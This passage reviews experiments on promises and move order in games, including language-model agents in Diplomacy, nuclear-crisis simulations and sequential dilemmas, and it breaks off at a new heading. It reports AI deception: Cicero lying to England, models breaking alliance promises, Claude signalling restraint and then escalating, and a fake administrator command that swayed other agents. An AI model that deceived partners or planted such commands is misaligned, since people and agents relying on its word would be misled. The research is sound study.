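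The payoffs were T=37, R=30, P=17 and S=0. By the formula for permanent punishment in the previous section, players can sustain cooperation if they put a weight of at least 0.35 on the next round. The 80% chance of continuing was well above that, but people without chat cooperated in only 49% of rounds. One conversation at the start raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round raised it only to 85%. An earlier experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler, in which people played one another, found that repeated conversation raised cooperation more than a single conversation did.

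Anwar and Georgalos think more conversation could add little because GPT-5.2 was already so predictable. It cooperated in the first round of about nine in ten games or more, with or without chat, and seldom defected first. Conversation mainly changed what people did. People nearly always kept their promises to cooperate, but they carried out only about half of their threats to punish a defection. An agent that relied on those threats to deter its partner from defecting would have overestimated how often defection was punished.

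The same GPT-5.2 ordered the expensive dish in every round of the Diner's Dilemma when it played with copies of itself. In a two-player game, an agent can punish its partner without hurting anyone else, which it can't do in a group of five diners. But the experiments also differ in their prompts, their payoffs and the kind of partner, so it's unclear which difference made GPT-5.2 cooperate in the two-player game.

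Statements about past behaviour can also help predict the next choice. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) told pairs of newer models how a round of the Prisoner's Dilemma had ended and let each decide whether to apologise. Each model then saw whether the other had apologised, and both made their next choice simultaneously. After apologising for a defection against a cooperator, Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated about 99% of the time, GPT-5.5 96%, Claude Opus 4.8 73% and Mistral Large 3 48%. When Claude didn't apologise, it cooperated only 41% of the time.

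An agent that apologises doesn't commit itself to anything, so it doesn't break a promise if it later defects. After Gemini apologised for defecting, its opponent, another copy of Gemini, cooperated only 46% of the time.

### Speaking order is not the only difference

In the two experiments by Shi and colleagues, the apparent effect of speaking order changes sign depending on which rounds one counts. Models broke 56.6% of the announcements when all the players had supposedly spoken at once. In the single-model groups that spoke in turn, the average over the six games and three models is 48.6% across all rounds, which might suggest that speaking in turn makes promises more reliable. But in the first round alone, which is the fairer comparison with a one-round game, the average is 70.3%.

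Neither comparison isolates speaking order, because the experiments differ in almost everything else as well.

| Experiment | Who wrote the messages | When players received them | Players | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* | The experimenters | All at once, in the prompt | One model and described partners | 1 |
| *When Agents Lie* | The models | In turn | Five models | 10 |
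| Lorè and colleagues | The models | Together | Two small models | 10 |
| *Multi-Level Analysis* | The models, with assigned personas | Between one choice and the next | Two or four copies of one model | 30 |
| Anwar and Georgalos | The players, in free conversation | As they wrote them | A person and GPT-5.2, or two people | Random, 5 on average |

The experiments also measure different outcomes. Shi and colleagues count broken announcements, Lorè and colleagues mainly measure how often players change their action, and Anwar and Georgalos measure cooperation. The speaking-position test in *When Agents Lie* compares speaking first with speaking last when all agents speak in turn, but it has no version in which they speak simultaneously.

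To isolate the effect, an experimenter would have to change only when each message arrives, keeping the models, prompts and payoffs the same. If the program that Lorè and colleagues used delivered the first message immediately instead of holding it back, the players would send their messages in turn but still act simultaneously.

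## Diplomacy and crisis games with sealed orders

Researchers have also put language models into much larger games, in which players negotiate freely, write their orders in secret and then learn at the same time what everyone did. The best known is the board game Diplomacy, and others simulate nuclear crises.

### A turn of Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power in the years before the First World War. The first power to own 18 of the map's 34 supply centres wins. Each turn begins with negotiation. In the version that Every's *AI Diplomacy* describes, each power can send up to five messages, either privately or to everyone. All the powers then secretly submit orders for their armies and fleets, and see one another's orders only when the results come out. Meta AI notes that no agreement is binding, so players have to trust one another to keep their promises.

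Diplomacy involves no luck. Each unit has a strength of 1, and a unit that supports another adds 1 to the other's strength. The stronger side wins, and a tie leaves the defender in place. A player therefore needs at least two units to take a defended territory, and the second often belongs to another player.

Suppose France has an army in Burgundy and wants Belgium, which a single English army holds. Germany has armies in the Ruhr and Munich, and promises to use the one in the Ruhr to support the French attack. With that support, France attacks with a strength of 2 against 1 and takes Belgium.

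Germany can break this promise by leaving its army idle, in which case France attacks with a strength of 1, ties with England and stays in Burgundy. Or Germany can send the army from the Ruhr into Burgundy, with support from Munich. The French army still fails to enter Belgium, and now faces an attack of strength 2 in Burgundy. Other French units can't help it defend, because the rules don't allow that help for a unit ordered to move. Germany takes Burgundy, which borders both Paris and Marseilles.

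France also had a cautious option. It could have kept its army in Burgundy and used another in Paris to support it.

| Germany's order | France attacks Belgium | France defends Burgundy |
|---|---|---|
| Support the attack | France takes Belgium | Nothing changes |
| Stay idle | Nothing changes | Nothing changes |
| Attack Burgundy | France loses Burgundy | Nothing changes |

If France could read Germany's orders first, it would attack in the top row and defend in the bottom one. With sealed orders, it has to choose before it knows which row it is in. It can't respond until the next turn, when the German army is already in Burgundy.

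Suppose France values taking Belgium at 1 and losing Burgundy at −2. If Germany sends the promised support with probability *k* and attacks with probability *a*, France gains on average by attacking Belgium when *k* is greater than 2*a*. Even if Germany keeps its word only 30% of the time, France still gains on average by attacking Belgium if Germany attacks less than 15% of the time and otherwise does nothing. France therefore needs to know how often Germany attacks as well as how often it keeps its word.

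Sealed orders also give France some protection. If Germany could read France's orders first, it would attack Burgundy only when France had left it undefended. With sealed orders, Germany may attack and find that France has defended it.

The orders soon become public, so each power builds up a record. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) points out that long-term trust can be critical because private talks don't bind anyone. In Gunboat Diplomacy, a version without messages, players show their intentions through their moves. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) gives the view of Zijlstra, an expert player, on Diplodocus, an agent that Meta built for this version. When it played Germany, traditionally a land power, Diplodocus relied mainly on its navy early in the game. Zijlstra still avoids the full opening because it stakes so much on one alliance that it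 feels "uncomfortably committal". A move like this can be more convincing than a message, because building fleets leaves Germany with fewer armies to attack its ally on land.

### Cicero's honesty

In 2022, Meta's Cicero became the first AI agent to play the full game of Diplomacy, including negotiation, at a human level. According to Meta AI, it played 40 games against 82 people and sent an average of 130 messages per game.

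Cicero's developers, Bakhtin and colleagues, tried to make it honest by linking its messages to its plans. A planning program chose the moves Cicero intended to make, and a language model then wrote messages to fit them. But the program kept planning as the talks continued, so Cicero could make a promise that matched its plan at the time and later adopt a plan that broke it.

*AI Deception* (Park et al., 2024) documents broken commitments in Cicero's games. In one, Cicero was playing France and agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea against England. It then told England that it would help defend the North Sea, and reported back to Germany once England believed it. Cicero had agreed to the attack before it made the promise, so a change of plan doesn't explain this case. In another game, Cicero attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement, and told the Russian player that it had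 expected Russia to attack first. If that was the real reason, sealed orders contributed to the breach, because Cicero couldn't check what Russia was about to do.

In 2024, Wongkamjan and colleagues ran about two dozen more games between Cicero and people and concluded that Cicero won mainly through better strategy, while its communication remained limited. Its victories therefore don't show that people found its promises persuasive.

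### How often language models keep their word

General-purpose language models can now play Diplomacy without special training. For *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) built software that describes the board in text and lists the legal orders. They used it to track the promises of four models from 2025: Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kimi K2 and Mistral Small. Each model played France in eight games, mostly against small open models, with three rounds of messages before each set of orders.

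Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o acted as judges. The first read France's messages, picked out promises and sorted them into four types. If it found several possible promises, it kept only the one it was most confident about. The second compared that promise with France's next orders and decided whether France had kept it. A promise counted as broken if France either failed to act on it or acted against it.

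Average break rates ranged from 35.2% for Gemini to 51.2% for Kimi. They depended heavily on what the model had promised to do.

| Type of promise | Qwen3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Kimi K2 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence, such as a non-aggression pact | 34.1% | 18.9% | 49.3% | 28.7% |
| Neutrality, or staying out of the way | 25.3% | 10.4% | 29.9% | 23.2% |
| Joining an attack | 62.3% | 59.8% | 61.6% | 78.1% |
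| Supporting another power's unit | 74.4% | 65.8% | 71.8% | 76.0% |

Kimi promised to join attacks about twice as often as Gemini did, but this explains little of the gap between their rates of broken promises. If Kimi had made the same mix of promises as Gemini, it would still have broken about 48% of them. Nearly all of the remaining gap comes from promises of defence and neutrality. The two models broke promises of attack and support at similar rates.

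Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understood how their promises would limit them strategically, and so kept the ones that were easy to keep and broke the ones that most restricted their freedom. The models also broke a higher share of their promises to immediate neighbours, which are a power's natural first allies and its eventual rivals.

The pattern could also come from clumsy play. A power can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but to keep a promise of support it has to give a specific order to a specific unit. Before the researchers revised their prompts to encourage attacks, 58.9% of Mistral Small's orders told a unit to stay where it was. A model that plays like this will keep most promises of neutrality and break most promises of support, even without any intent to deceive.

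### Mistakes that look like betrayal

The game rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders as invalid. The software then prompted the model again and, if that failed, made the unit hold. An ally waiting for support would see the same result whether the model had betrayed it or had written the order incorrectly.

Invalid orders probably don't explain most of the broken promises. If 14% of orders are invalid, that alone would break 14% of promises that need one order and 26% of those that need two. Both rates are far below the 66% to 76% of support promises that were broken. But support orders may be invalid more often than others, since they have to name the ally's exact move. Duffy and colleagues identify invalid support orders as one of the main problems in their early experiments.

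The judges could also make mistakes. In a check on 50 messages, three judges agreed 84% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for the agreement that would arise by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The researchers report a kappa of 0.5, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement 68% of the time. The judges thus closed half of the gap between chance and perfect agreement. All three were also copies of GPT-4o with different settings for randomness, so they could have agreed on the same wrong answer.

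Judging errors matter most where the measured rate of broken promises is low. If a judge wrongly marked one kept promise in ten as broken, a model that kept every promise would appear to break 10% of them, which is almost exactly Gemini's rate for promises of neutrality. An error rate of that size is much too small to explain why Gemini's rate for promises of support is 66%.

Eight games per model is also a small sample. Each game could last 50 rounds of orders, so a model could make many promises, but promises within the same game are closely connected. A single long war between France and England could produce a series of broken promises. The tracked model always played France, so the rates may also reflect France's position on the map.

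### Promises that restrain, and listeners that believe too much

Duffy and colleagues found a hint that negotiation restrained one of the stronger players. Their score adds up the years a power survives and the centres it holds, with a bonus for winning early. Without messages, OpenAI's o3 scored 3.1 points more than Kimi K2. With messages, its lead fell to 0.65, which could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that o3's good relationships made it reluctant to take territory from its allies. If so, messages influenced its actions even though nothing enforced them. But the scores don't show whether o3 kept more of its promises, and messages may have helped Kimi in some other way.

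In a separate test of what listeners would believe, the researchers set up a game in which the other six powers, all played by Mistral Small, regarded Turkey as an enemy. They told the model playing Turkey to win the others over by a particular method. Lies softened a power's attitude 11% of the time, while appeals to reason, empathy or fairness had little effect. A fake administrator's command to obey Turkey worked 31% of the time.

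Aumann's argument assumes a listener that asks why the speaker would want it to believe a promise. A listener that obeys a fake command doesn't ask this, so a false promise can work on it even when the speaker's reason for lying is obvious.

### Signals and actions in a nuclear crisis

In Payne's simulation, the models choose their public signals and private actions from the same ladder of 30 options, so the simulation doesn't need a judge to interpret promises. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, six for each pair of models and one for each model against itself.

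The side that takes the more aggressive action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead wins the game. An agent therefore gains by escalating if its rival trusts its signal of restraint and responds with restraint.

The models' actions matched their signals about 70% of the time overall. The rate was 72% to 75% for Claude and GPT-5.2, but only 50% for Gemini. Claude's rate varied with how far it escalated.

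| Level of Claude's action | Matched its signal | Less aggressive than its signal | More aggressive than its signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (below 200 on a scale that ends at 1,000) | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Middle (200 to 500) | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| High (above 500) | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust at low stakes and exploiting it at high stakes. Claude's rivals could see its record, but they didn't adapt. They rated its recent signals "highly credible" 51% of the time and "not credible" 8% of the time.

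The table exaggerates how misleading an individual signal was, because it sorts turns by what Claude did, while a rival has to start from what Claude signalled. There are few options above a high action and many below it, so a high action that doesn't match its signal will usually exceed it. From the table and Claude's overall match rate, we estimate that about four-fifths of its actions were at the low level, and that it exceeded its signal on roughly one turn in six. Its rivals' ratings were therefore reasonable as averages, but the turns on which it exceeded its signals tended to be the most dangerous.

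An agent's record on small promises may therefore be a poor predictor of whether it will keep large ones, because the deviation gain rises with the stakes. A rival that had kept separate records for mild and severe crises would have had a better chance of noticing the difference.

### GPT-5.2 under a deadline

Nine of the 21 games had no stated deadline. GPT-5.2 played four of these against other models and lost them all because its rivals trusted its promises. It signalled restraint and then acted with restraint, so they learned that they could escalate safely. Similarly, in Snowdrift, an agent that believes its partner's promise to cooperate does best to defect.

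With a deadline, GPT-5.2 won six of eight games against the other models, and the median of its highest action per game rose from 175 to 900. This fits the unravelling argument, but the deadline games also had different scenarios, including threats to a regime's survival and fears of a first strike, so the deadline may not have caused the whole change. Half of these games ended more than two turns before the deadline.

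Payne's main example is a game against Gemini in which GPT-5.2 had often signalled more aggression than it carried out. On turn 18, it signalled an aggression level of 350 but acted at 80. On turn 19, it launched a large nuclear attack and won. Payne describes this as exploiting a reputation for restraint.

However, GPT-5.2 kept its word on the turn when it attacked. It signalled 725 and chose 725, and the simulation's accident rule then raised the action to 1,000. According to Payne's account of the rules, Gemini would not see that signal until the following turn, which never came. Gemini had to predict the move from GPT-5.2's past behaviour, which misled it.

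The accident also shows how counting mismatches between signals and actions can overstate deception. Nuclear-level actions had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming more severe than the model had chosen, and 86% of the games included at least one accident. Payne lists GPT-5.2's action on the final turn as 1,000, the result of the accident, although the model had chosen 725. If Payne used the same method for the overall match rates, some accidents were counted as broken signals, much as Duffy and colleagues may have counted some invalid orders as broken promises.

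High credibility led to very different outcomes when the models played copies of themselves. Two copies of Claude mostly believed each other's signals, and their game reached nuclear use on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, but played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. These are single games, so chance may explain much of the contrast, but an agent can be just as credible by reliably carrying out its threats as by reliably keeping the peace.

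### Launches that nobody could see

In *Age of LLM*, Ricci (2026) had 15 language models play 54 matches of a two-player strategy game. Each player mines uranium, builds a missile silo and searches a partly hidden map for the enemy's base. A player that has found the base can launch a missile once it has a working silo and 25 units of uranium.

The players in this game take turns, but a launch stays secret and takes effect only after both have acted, so launches are simultaneous moves. A player that launches alone wins, but if both launch, both lose.

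A launch decided 46 of the 54 matches. In each, the winner launched once and the loser never did, so mutual destruction never occurred. Ricci attributes this largely to the rules rather than to a failure of deterrence between the models. The loser could have launched on the same turn only if it happened to be ready and decided to launch without knowing that a missile was coming.

The scoring gives a further reason, because a win is worth 3 points while a defeat and mutual destruction are both worth 0. A player that can launch wins at once by launching if its rival hasn't, and gets 0 whatever it does if its rival has, so it should launch as soon as it can. A threat to retaliate has little force, because retaliation takes away the rival's 3 points without giving the victim any.

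Ricci later added a warning that tells a player about an enemy launch if that player can currently see the enemy's silo. Only two of the matches included the warning, and neither triggered it. If players received such warnings, we could see how models respond to a visible launch. The scoring would have to change too, since a player that sees the missile coming still gains no points by firing back.

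### Agreements that the models refused

The models in Ricci's matches exchanged 1,804 free messages but reached few agreements. They accepted 3 of 46 proposed ceasefires and 1 of 14 peace offers. They also accepted 3 of 59 ultimatums, which gave half a point to the side that surrendered.

The refusals of peace don't necessarily show distrust. Accepting peace ends the match immediately and gives each side 1 point, so neither has to rely on the other's later behaviour. But a player with an even chance of winning can expect 1.5 points by continuing, and should accept peace only if its chance of winning is below one third.

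Ceasefires are riskier to accept. The game enforces a ceasefire by barring ordinary attacks for three turns, but either side can still launch a missile, the action that decides most matches, if it uses six extra units of uranium. The ceasefire also prevents a player from using tanks to destroy its rival's silo before a launch.

The one successful offer of peace depended on a claim that the listener couldn't verify. DeepSeek V4 Pro told GLM 5.2 that it had 25 units of uranium and a working silo, and demanded a draw. GLM 5.2, which had only 11 units, accepted, explaining that DeepSeek's position was credible and that it couldn't reach the silo in time itself. Ricci's record shows that DeepSeek had 24 units, so its claim was slightly false, but GLM 5.2 was right about the danger because DeepSeek needed only one more unit to launch.

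### What sealed orders can explain

None of these studies compares sealed orders with visible ones. Duffy and colleagues kept Diplomacy's usual secret orders, Payne made every move simultaneous, and Ricci kept launches secret except in one special case, which never arose. Their results therefore show how the models behaved under secrecy, but not how much of that behaviour was due to the secrecy.

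Duffy and colleagues have built a tool that researchers could use to make the comparison in Diplomacy. It freezes a game at an important moment and replays a single phase up to 120 times for less than $10. A researcher could freeze the game after Germany has promised to support the attack on Belgium. In some replays, France and Germany would both write sealed orders, and in others, one would read the other's orders before writing its own, with each power going first in some replays. Early phases would be the most useful, because late in the game the prize for winning can outweigh everything else.

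A player wins Diplomacy by controlling 18 of the map's 34 supply centres, so two allies cannot both win. Suppose France has 17 and its ally has left a neighbouring centre undefended. If France takes it, the game ends before anyone can punish France for breaking its word. This is true whether orders are sealed or open. Seeing France's order first helps the ally only if it has a unit close enough to defend the centre.

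The models' results are consistent with this incentive. Every, which ran public Diplomacy matches between models in 2025, reported that the most successful models learned to lie and betray, while Claude often chose peace over victory. Duffy and colleagues found that other powers' opinions of a player usually fell as it gained centres. The other players may have been responding to broken promises, but they also had good reason to fear a power close to winning, even if it had kept every promise.

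Payne's and Ricci's games both reward defeating the other side. In Payne's simulation, one side's territorial gain is the other's loss, and in Ricci's game, a win is worth three times as much as a draw. The two firms in the repair-records deal don't have to defeat each other, and both can earn 3 every month for as long as they share. Break rates from games with a single winner are therefore a poor guide to how often agents would break a promise in a lasting business relationship, even one where they also move in secret.

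## What happens when one side acts first and is seen

The Diplomacy and crisis studies kept moves secret, but economists have had people play simpler games both simultaneously and sequentially. Most of these experiments leave out promises, so they show how people behave when they can respond to each other's actions and don't have to rely on words.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma in both orders

In *Prisoners and their dilemma* (2013), Khadjavi and Lange had women in a German prison and female students play the Prisoner's Dilemma simultaneously or in turn. *Economists finally test prisoner's dilemma on prisoners* (Los Angeles Times, 2013) reports that each player got 7 points if both cooperated and 3 if both defected. If only one defected, she got 9 and her partner got 1. In the sequential version, players first chose as first movers, then saw a randomly drawn partner's choice and chose again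 as second movers.

When players moved simultaneously, 37% of students and 55% of prisoners cooperated. When they moved in turn, 63% of students cooperated as first movers, while the prisoners' rate hardly changed. According to ZME Science, both players cooperated in 13% of student pairs in the simultaneous game and 39% in the sequential one.

These figures imply that about 62% of student second movers repaid cooperation, although each could have earned 9 instead of 7 by defecting. A first mover who cooperated could expect about 4.7 points (0.62 × 7 + 0.38 × 1). If she defected and her partner did the same, she would get 3. In the simultaneous game, a player earns 2 points less by cooperating, whatever her partner does. Taking turns gave even a selfish first mover a reason to cooperate, because most second movers weren't purely selfish.

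Prisoners and students behaved identically as second movers, so prisoners had as much reason as students to cooperate when moving first. Lange suggested that prisoners may have found it harder to guess how other prisoners would respond, and so were less willing to risk exploitation. A visible first move encourages cooperation only if the first mover expects the other side to cooperate in return.

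That expectation should depend on how much the second mover gives up by reciprocating. *The Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma* (Clark and Sefton, 2001) varied the payoffs of a sequential game played in Britain and the United States. The first mover's choice influenced cooperation more than any other factor examined, including the payoffs, the country and the players' gender. But second movers reciprocated cooperation less often when they gave up more by doing so, and cooperation declined as people repeated the game.

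The same pattern appears in data from Van Leeuwen and Alger, who asked 112 people what they would do in each role of six sequential dilemmas. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) reprints the results. For three of the dilemmas, the table also gives the average amount a first mover would have earned against these second movers.

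| Payoffs (T, R, P, S) | Second mover's gain from defecting on a cooperator | First movers who cooperated | Second movers who repaid cooperation | First mover's average from cooperating | First mover's average from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 45, 15, 10 | 45 | 18% | 15% | 15.3 | 22.5 |
| 90, 65, 25, 10 | 25 | 29% | 31% | 27.1 | 27.0 |
| 80, 75, 30, 20 | 5 | 43% | 50% | 47.5 | 32.0 |

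Cooperating first was a bad bet when the second mover could gain 45 by defecting, roughly an even bet when the gain was 25, and a good bet when it was 5. So making the first move visible doesn't make cooperation safe in every Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Repeated games and instant replies

If the agents repeat the game and are equally patient, taking turns doesn't change whether mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium, but it can change how often people cooperate. Ghidoni and Suetens (2020) report an experiment on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which taking turns raised the cooperation rate by around 40 percentage points when incentives to cooperate were intermediate. People cooperated very little when the incentives were very low and very often when they were very high, whether they took turns or moved simultaneously.

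The repair-records deal shows why the middle range might be special. Suppose each maintenance agent puts a weight of 0.6 on the next month, and either uses the grim trigger or always withholds. Adding up the weighted payoffs for all months gives each agent these totals:

| | Partner uses the grim trigger | Partner always withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Use the grim trigger | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| Always withhold | 6.5 | 2.5 |

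This is a Stag Hunt. With sealed orders, an agent should use the grim trigger only if it thinks its partner is more than 50% likely to do the same. If the weight is 0.9, the threshold falls to 1 in 17, so even a wary agent should cooperate. If the weight is below 0.5, cooperation isn't an equilibrium. Between those two values, each agent's doubts about the other can prevent a deal that both want, and a visible first move removes the second mover's doubts. Ghidoni and Suetens likewise attribute the effect to sequential play reducing uncertainty about what the other player will do.

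In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) let pairs of people switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment for 60 seconds while their earnings accumulated. The median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90% in most versions. It was less than half that when the researchers divided the period into eight rounds, and close to zero when people chose only once.

A fast reply leaves a defector little time to profit. Suppose the maintenance agents earned their monthly payoffs every second and each took half a second to react. An agent that defected would gain 2 × 0.5 = 1 before its partner responded, then lose 2 for every second that remained, so it would benefit from defecting only in the last second. Neither agent has to go first, which suggests that a quick, visible response can support cooperation without a fixed order of moves.

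### Words against past actions

An agent that can't see its partner's current move may still know what the partner did last time. Duffy and Feltovich (2000), in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, compared knowing a partner's last move with hearing a promise. Students in Pittsburgh played ten rounds each of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and Snowdrift, with a new partner every round. In one condition, a randomly chosen player in each pair told the other what they intended to do. In another, the other player saw what the chosen player had done in the previous round with a different partner. Both players then chose simultaneously.

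| Game | Deviation gain | Cooperation with no information | Cooperation with messages | Cooperation with past actions visible | Promises to cooperate that senders kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 10 | 22% | 40% | 40% | 51% |
| Stag Hunt | −15 | 61% | 84% | 76% | 92% |
| Snowdrift | 10 | 54% | 56% | 63% | 62% |

Senders kept nearly all their promises in the Stag Hunt, where breaking one would have cost them money if their partner cooperated. They kept about half in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where they always earned more by defecting.

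In the Stag Hunt, messages also predicted the sender's next move better than past actions did, matching it 89% of the time compared with 80%. Past actions were the better predictor in the other two games. They matched the next move 72% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma, compared with 63% for messages, and 67% of the time in Snowdrift, compared with 54% for messages.

This Stag Hunt was an easy test of promises because a defector earned 55 whatever its partner did. A defector had nothing to gain from being trusted, so Aumann's objection didn't apply. In a Stag Hunt where a defector profits from its partner's trust, past actions might well have been a better guide than promises.

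### When words and deeds conflict

Duffy and Feltovich (2006) ran a follow-up experiment, reported in *Words, Deeds, and Lies*, in which people could see both a message and the sender's last action. Seeing both didn't increase cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, people cooperated 35% of the time, compared with 40% when they could see only one.

The average combines cases where the message and the past action agreed with cases where they conflicted. Outcomes were at least as good as with a single signal when the two agreed, but when they conflicted in the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Stag Hunt, people did about as well as with no information.

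In another condition, receivers could also see what the sender had announced in the previous round, so they could tell whether it had lied. The table covers every time a sender with such a record promised to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

| Sender's previous round | Sender kept the new promise | Receiver cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Promised to cooperate and did | 152 of 179 (85%) | 77 of 179 (43%) |
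| Announced defection but cooperated | 9 of 14 (64%) | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| Announced defection and defected | 14 of 53 (26%) | 23 of 53 (43%) |
| Promised to cooperate but defected | 7 of 93 (8%) | 16 of 93 (17%) |

The same promise was therefore ten times as reliable from some senders as from others. The contrast was even sharper in the Stag Hunt, although people rarely broke promises in that game. Senders who had just kept a promise to cooperate kept 374 of their next 377, while those who had just broken one kept 1 of 18.

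Receivers made only partial use of this information. They cooperated just as often with senders who had honestly announced a defection as with senders who had kept a promise to cooperate, although the second group was more than three times as likely to keep the new promise. But the possibility of checking may have affected senders, who kept 55% of their promises to cooperate when receivers could detect past lies and 45% when receivers could see only the past action.

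A good record was also a less reliable sign that a sender would keep a promise in the final round, when there was no later partner to impress. Among senders who had just kept one promise and made another, the share who kept the new one fell to 70%.

These players still moved simultaneously, so the experiment supports the view that observation matters more than order. Bracht and Feltovich studied a trust game that comes closer to testing a second mover's promise. An investor first decides whether to rely on an allocator, who then decides whether to share the proceeds. They let the investor receive a message from the allocator, see the allocator's previous decision, or both. Seeing the decision substantially increased cooperation, but the message had little effect. This fits the earlier argument that a visible first move leaves the first mover dependent on the other side's promise.

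### When people know the order but can't see the move

Experiments that compare simultaneous and sequential moves usually change both when people choose and what they can see. *Virtual Observability in Sequential Play* (Capra, Holt and Lin, 2025) changed only the timing. Its 108 participants sometimes knew that one player had already chosen but couldn't see the choice, so the game still counted as simultaneous.

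One of the games was the Traveler's Dilemma. Two travelers each claim between 4 and 8 units for identical damaged antiques. If the claims are equal, each traveler gets that amount. Otherwise, both get the lower claim, with a bonus of 1 for the traveler who made it and a penalty of 1 for the other. A traveler who expects a claim of 8 can claim 7.5 and collect 8.5. The same reasoning applies to every claim above 4, so the only equilibrium is for both to claim 4.

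If the second traveller could see the first claim, the first traveller would do best to claim 8. The second would undercut it by half a unit, leaving the first traveller with 7.5 − 1 = 6.5, whereas claiming 4 would earn only 4. People who treated their hidden claim as if it were visible should therefore have claimed more when they went first.

First movers did the opposite, claiming 5.57 on average, while second movers claimed 6.14. Among first movers, 37% chose the minimum, compared with 26% of players in the simultaneous version and 15% of second movers. Timing alone thus changed behaviour, pushing first movers towards the outcome that is worse for both. Capra and colleagues suggest that going first made people think harder about strategy. The effect was modest, however, as the average claim across both roles was 5.86, compared with 5.94 in the simultaneous version.

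In a trust game that the same people played, timing made no detectable difference. Investors put in 1.94 units on average when they chose first and 1.98 when they chose second. Trustees also chose to return similar amounts in both orders. Capra and colleagues think concerns about fairness may have outweighed any effect of timing.

Timing has had clearer effects in games with several equilibria. Capra and colleagues cite a 1993 experiment by Cooper and others on a game like the couple's choice between the opera and the prize fight. When people knew which player had chosen first, they tended to settle on the outcome that player preferred, even though the choice was hidden. In Snowdrift, merely telling two agents that one has already chosen might lead the other to shovel. To isolate the effect of seeing a move, an experimenter should therefore keep the timing the same and change only whether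 the second agent can see the first agent's move.

Experimenters can also do the reverse, letting players see earlier moves while hiding their place in the order. A last mover who doesn't know that it is last might cooperate in case others follow. Gallice and Monzón worked out when this should happen in a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each member of a group chooses once and that choice counts against every other member. If there are *n* players and each sees the last *m* moves, all of them can cooperate in equilibrium if

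$$\frac{T-R}{R-P} \le 1-\frac{2m}{n+m-1}.$$

Each player cooperates unless it sees a defection, because its own defection would make later players defect too. For five players who each see two moves, the limit is 1/3. In the repair-records deal, the left-hand side is 2/2 = 1, which is too high for any group size.

Anwar, Georgalos and SenGupta (2025) tested the idea on groups of five in *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*. They classified about 30% of participants as behaving the way the theory predicts, while the majority defected to benefit from others' cooperation. Hiding the last position therefore doesn't reliably solve the last mover's problem, at least among people.

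### Language models that respond to a visible move

Lu and colleagues gave the six sequential dilemmas to GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. Each reply gave the model's choice as first mover and its choices as second mover after seeing cooperation and after seeing defection. They ran 50 sessions.

| Choice | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates as first mover | 30% | 97% |
| Cooperates after seeing cooperation | 31% | 98% |
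| Cooperates after seeing defection | 6% | 2% |

People responded to the payoffs, but GPT-4o hardly did. It repaid cooperation at least 90% of the time in every dilemma, including the one where defecting would have doubled its payoff from 45 to 90. It predicted that others would repay cooperation only 67% of the time.

GPT-4o's response to defection depended on the prompt. When Lu and colleagues gave it the exact instructions the human participants had received, the model cooperated even after the first mover had defected. An agent that does this loses the protection of moving second, because it sees the breach but doesn't respond to it.

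Two small reasoning models from OpenAI, o3-mini and o4-mini, almost never cooperated, whether they moved first or second. If GPT-4o moved first against o4-mini, it would nearly always cooperate, and o4-mini would then defect. If GPT-4o moved first against another copy of itself, both would nearly always cooperate.

These results show how each model would act after seeing the other side's move. They don't measure promise-keeping, because the models made no promises and had no actual partner. A model that already repays cooperation 98% of the time could improve little by promising to do so, while a model that never does would have to change its behaviour completely to keep that promise.

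### Taking or passing a growing pot

In the Centipede Game, the temptation to take the larger share grows with every turn. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) uses a pot that starts at 40 and grows by 40 each turn. Players A and B alternate for up to six decisions. On each turn, a player can either pass or end the game by taking 75% of the pot and leaving 25% for the other. If B passes at the sixth decision, both get nothing in one version of the game and split the pot equally in the other.

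At the third decision, A can take 90. If it passes and B takes, A gets only 40. If B passes too, A can take 150 at the fifth decision. A therefore does better by passing if it thinks the chance that B will pass is above 5/11, or about 45%. But in either version, B earns more by taking than by passing at the sixth decision, so by backward induction, A takes at the first.

The eight models that Saponara and colleagues tested ranged from ones that took at almost every decision to GPT-5.1, which always passed in the version of the game that ended in an equal split. In the version that could end with nothing for either player, GPT-5.1 wasn't likely to take until the second half. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released less than six months later, took with near certainty from the third decision onwards in both versions.

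An early pass by GPT-5.4 would be a poor guide to what it does later. Suppose GPT-5.4 plays as A and passes at the first decision, and B passes in return. GPT-5.4 then takes 90 and B gets 30, though B could have taken 60 a turn earlier. A firm that had learned to trust an agent running on GPT-5.1 could make the same mistake as B if the agent's owner upgraded the model without telling anyone.

Saponara and colleagues asked about each decision separately, with reasoning switched off, and used the probabilities the model gave to its first word to calculate how likely it was to take the money. No two models played a full game against each other, and none promised to pass. The results measure how likely each model is to pass when its partner will move next, which is when it would have to keep such a promise.

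### False promises in open view

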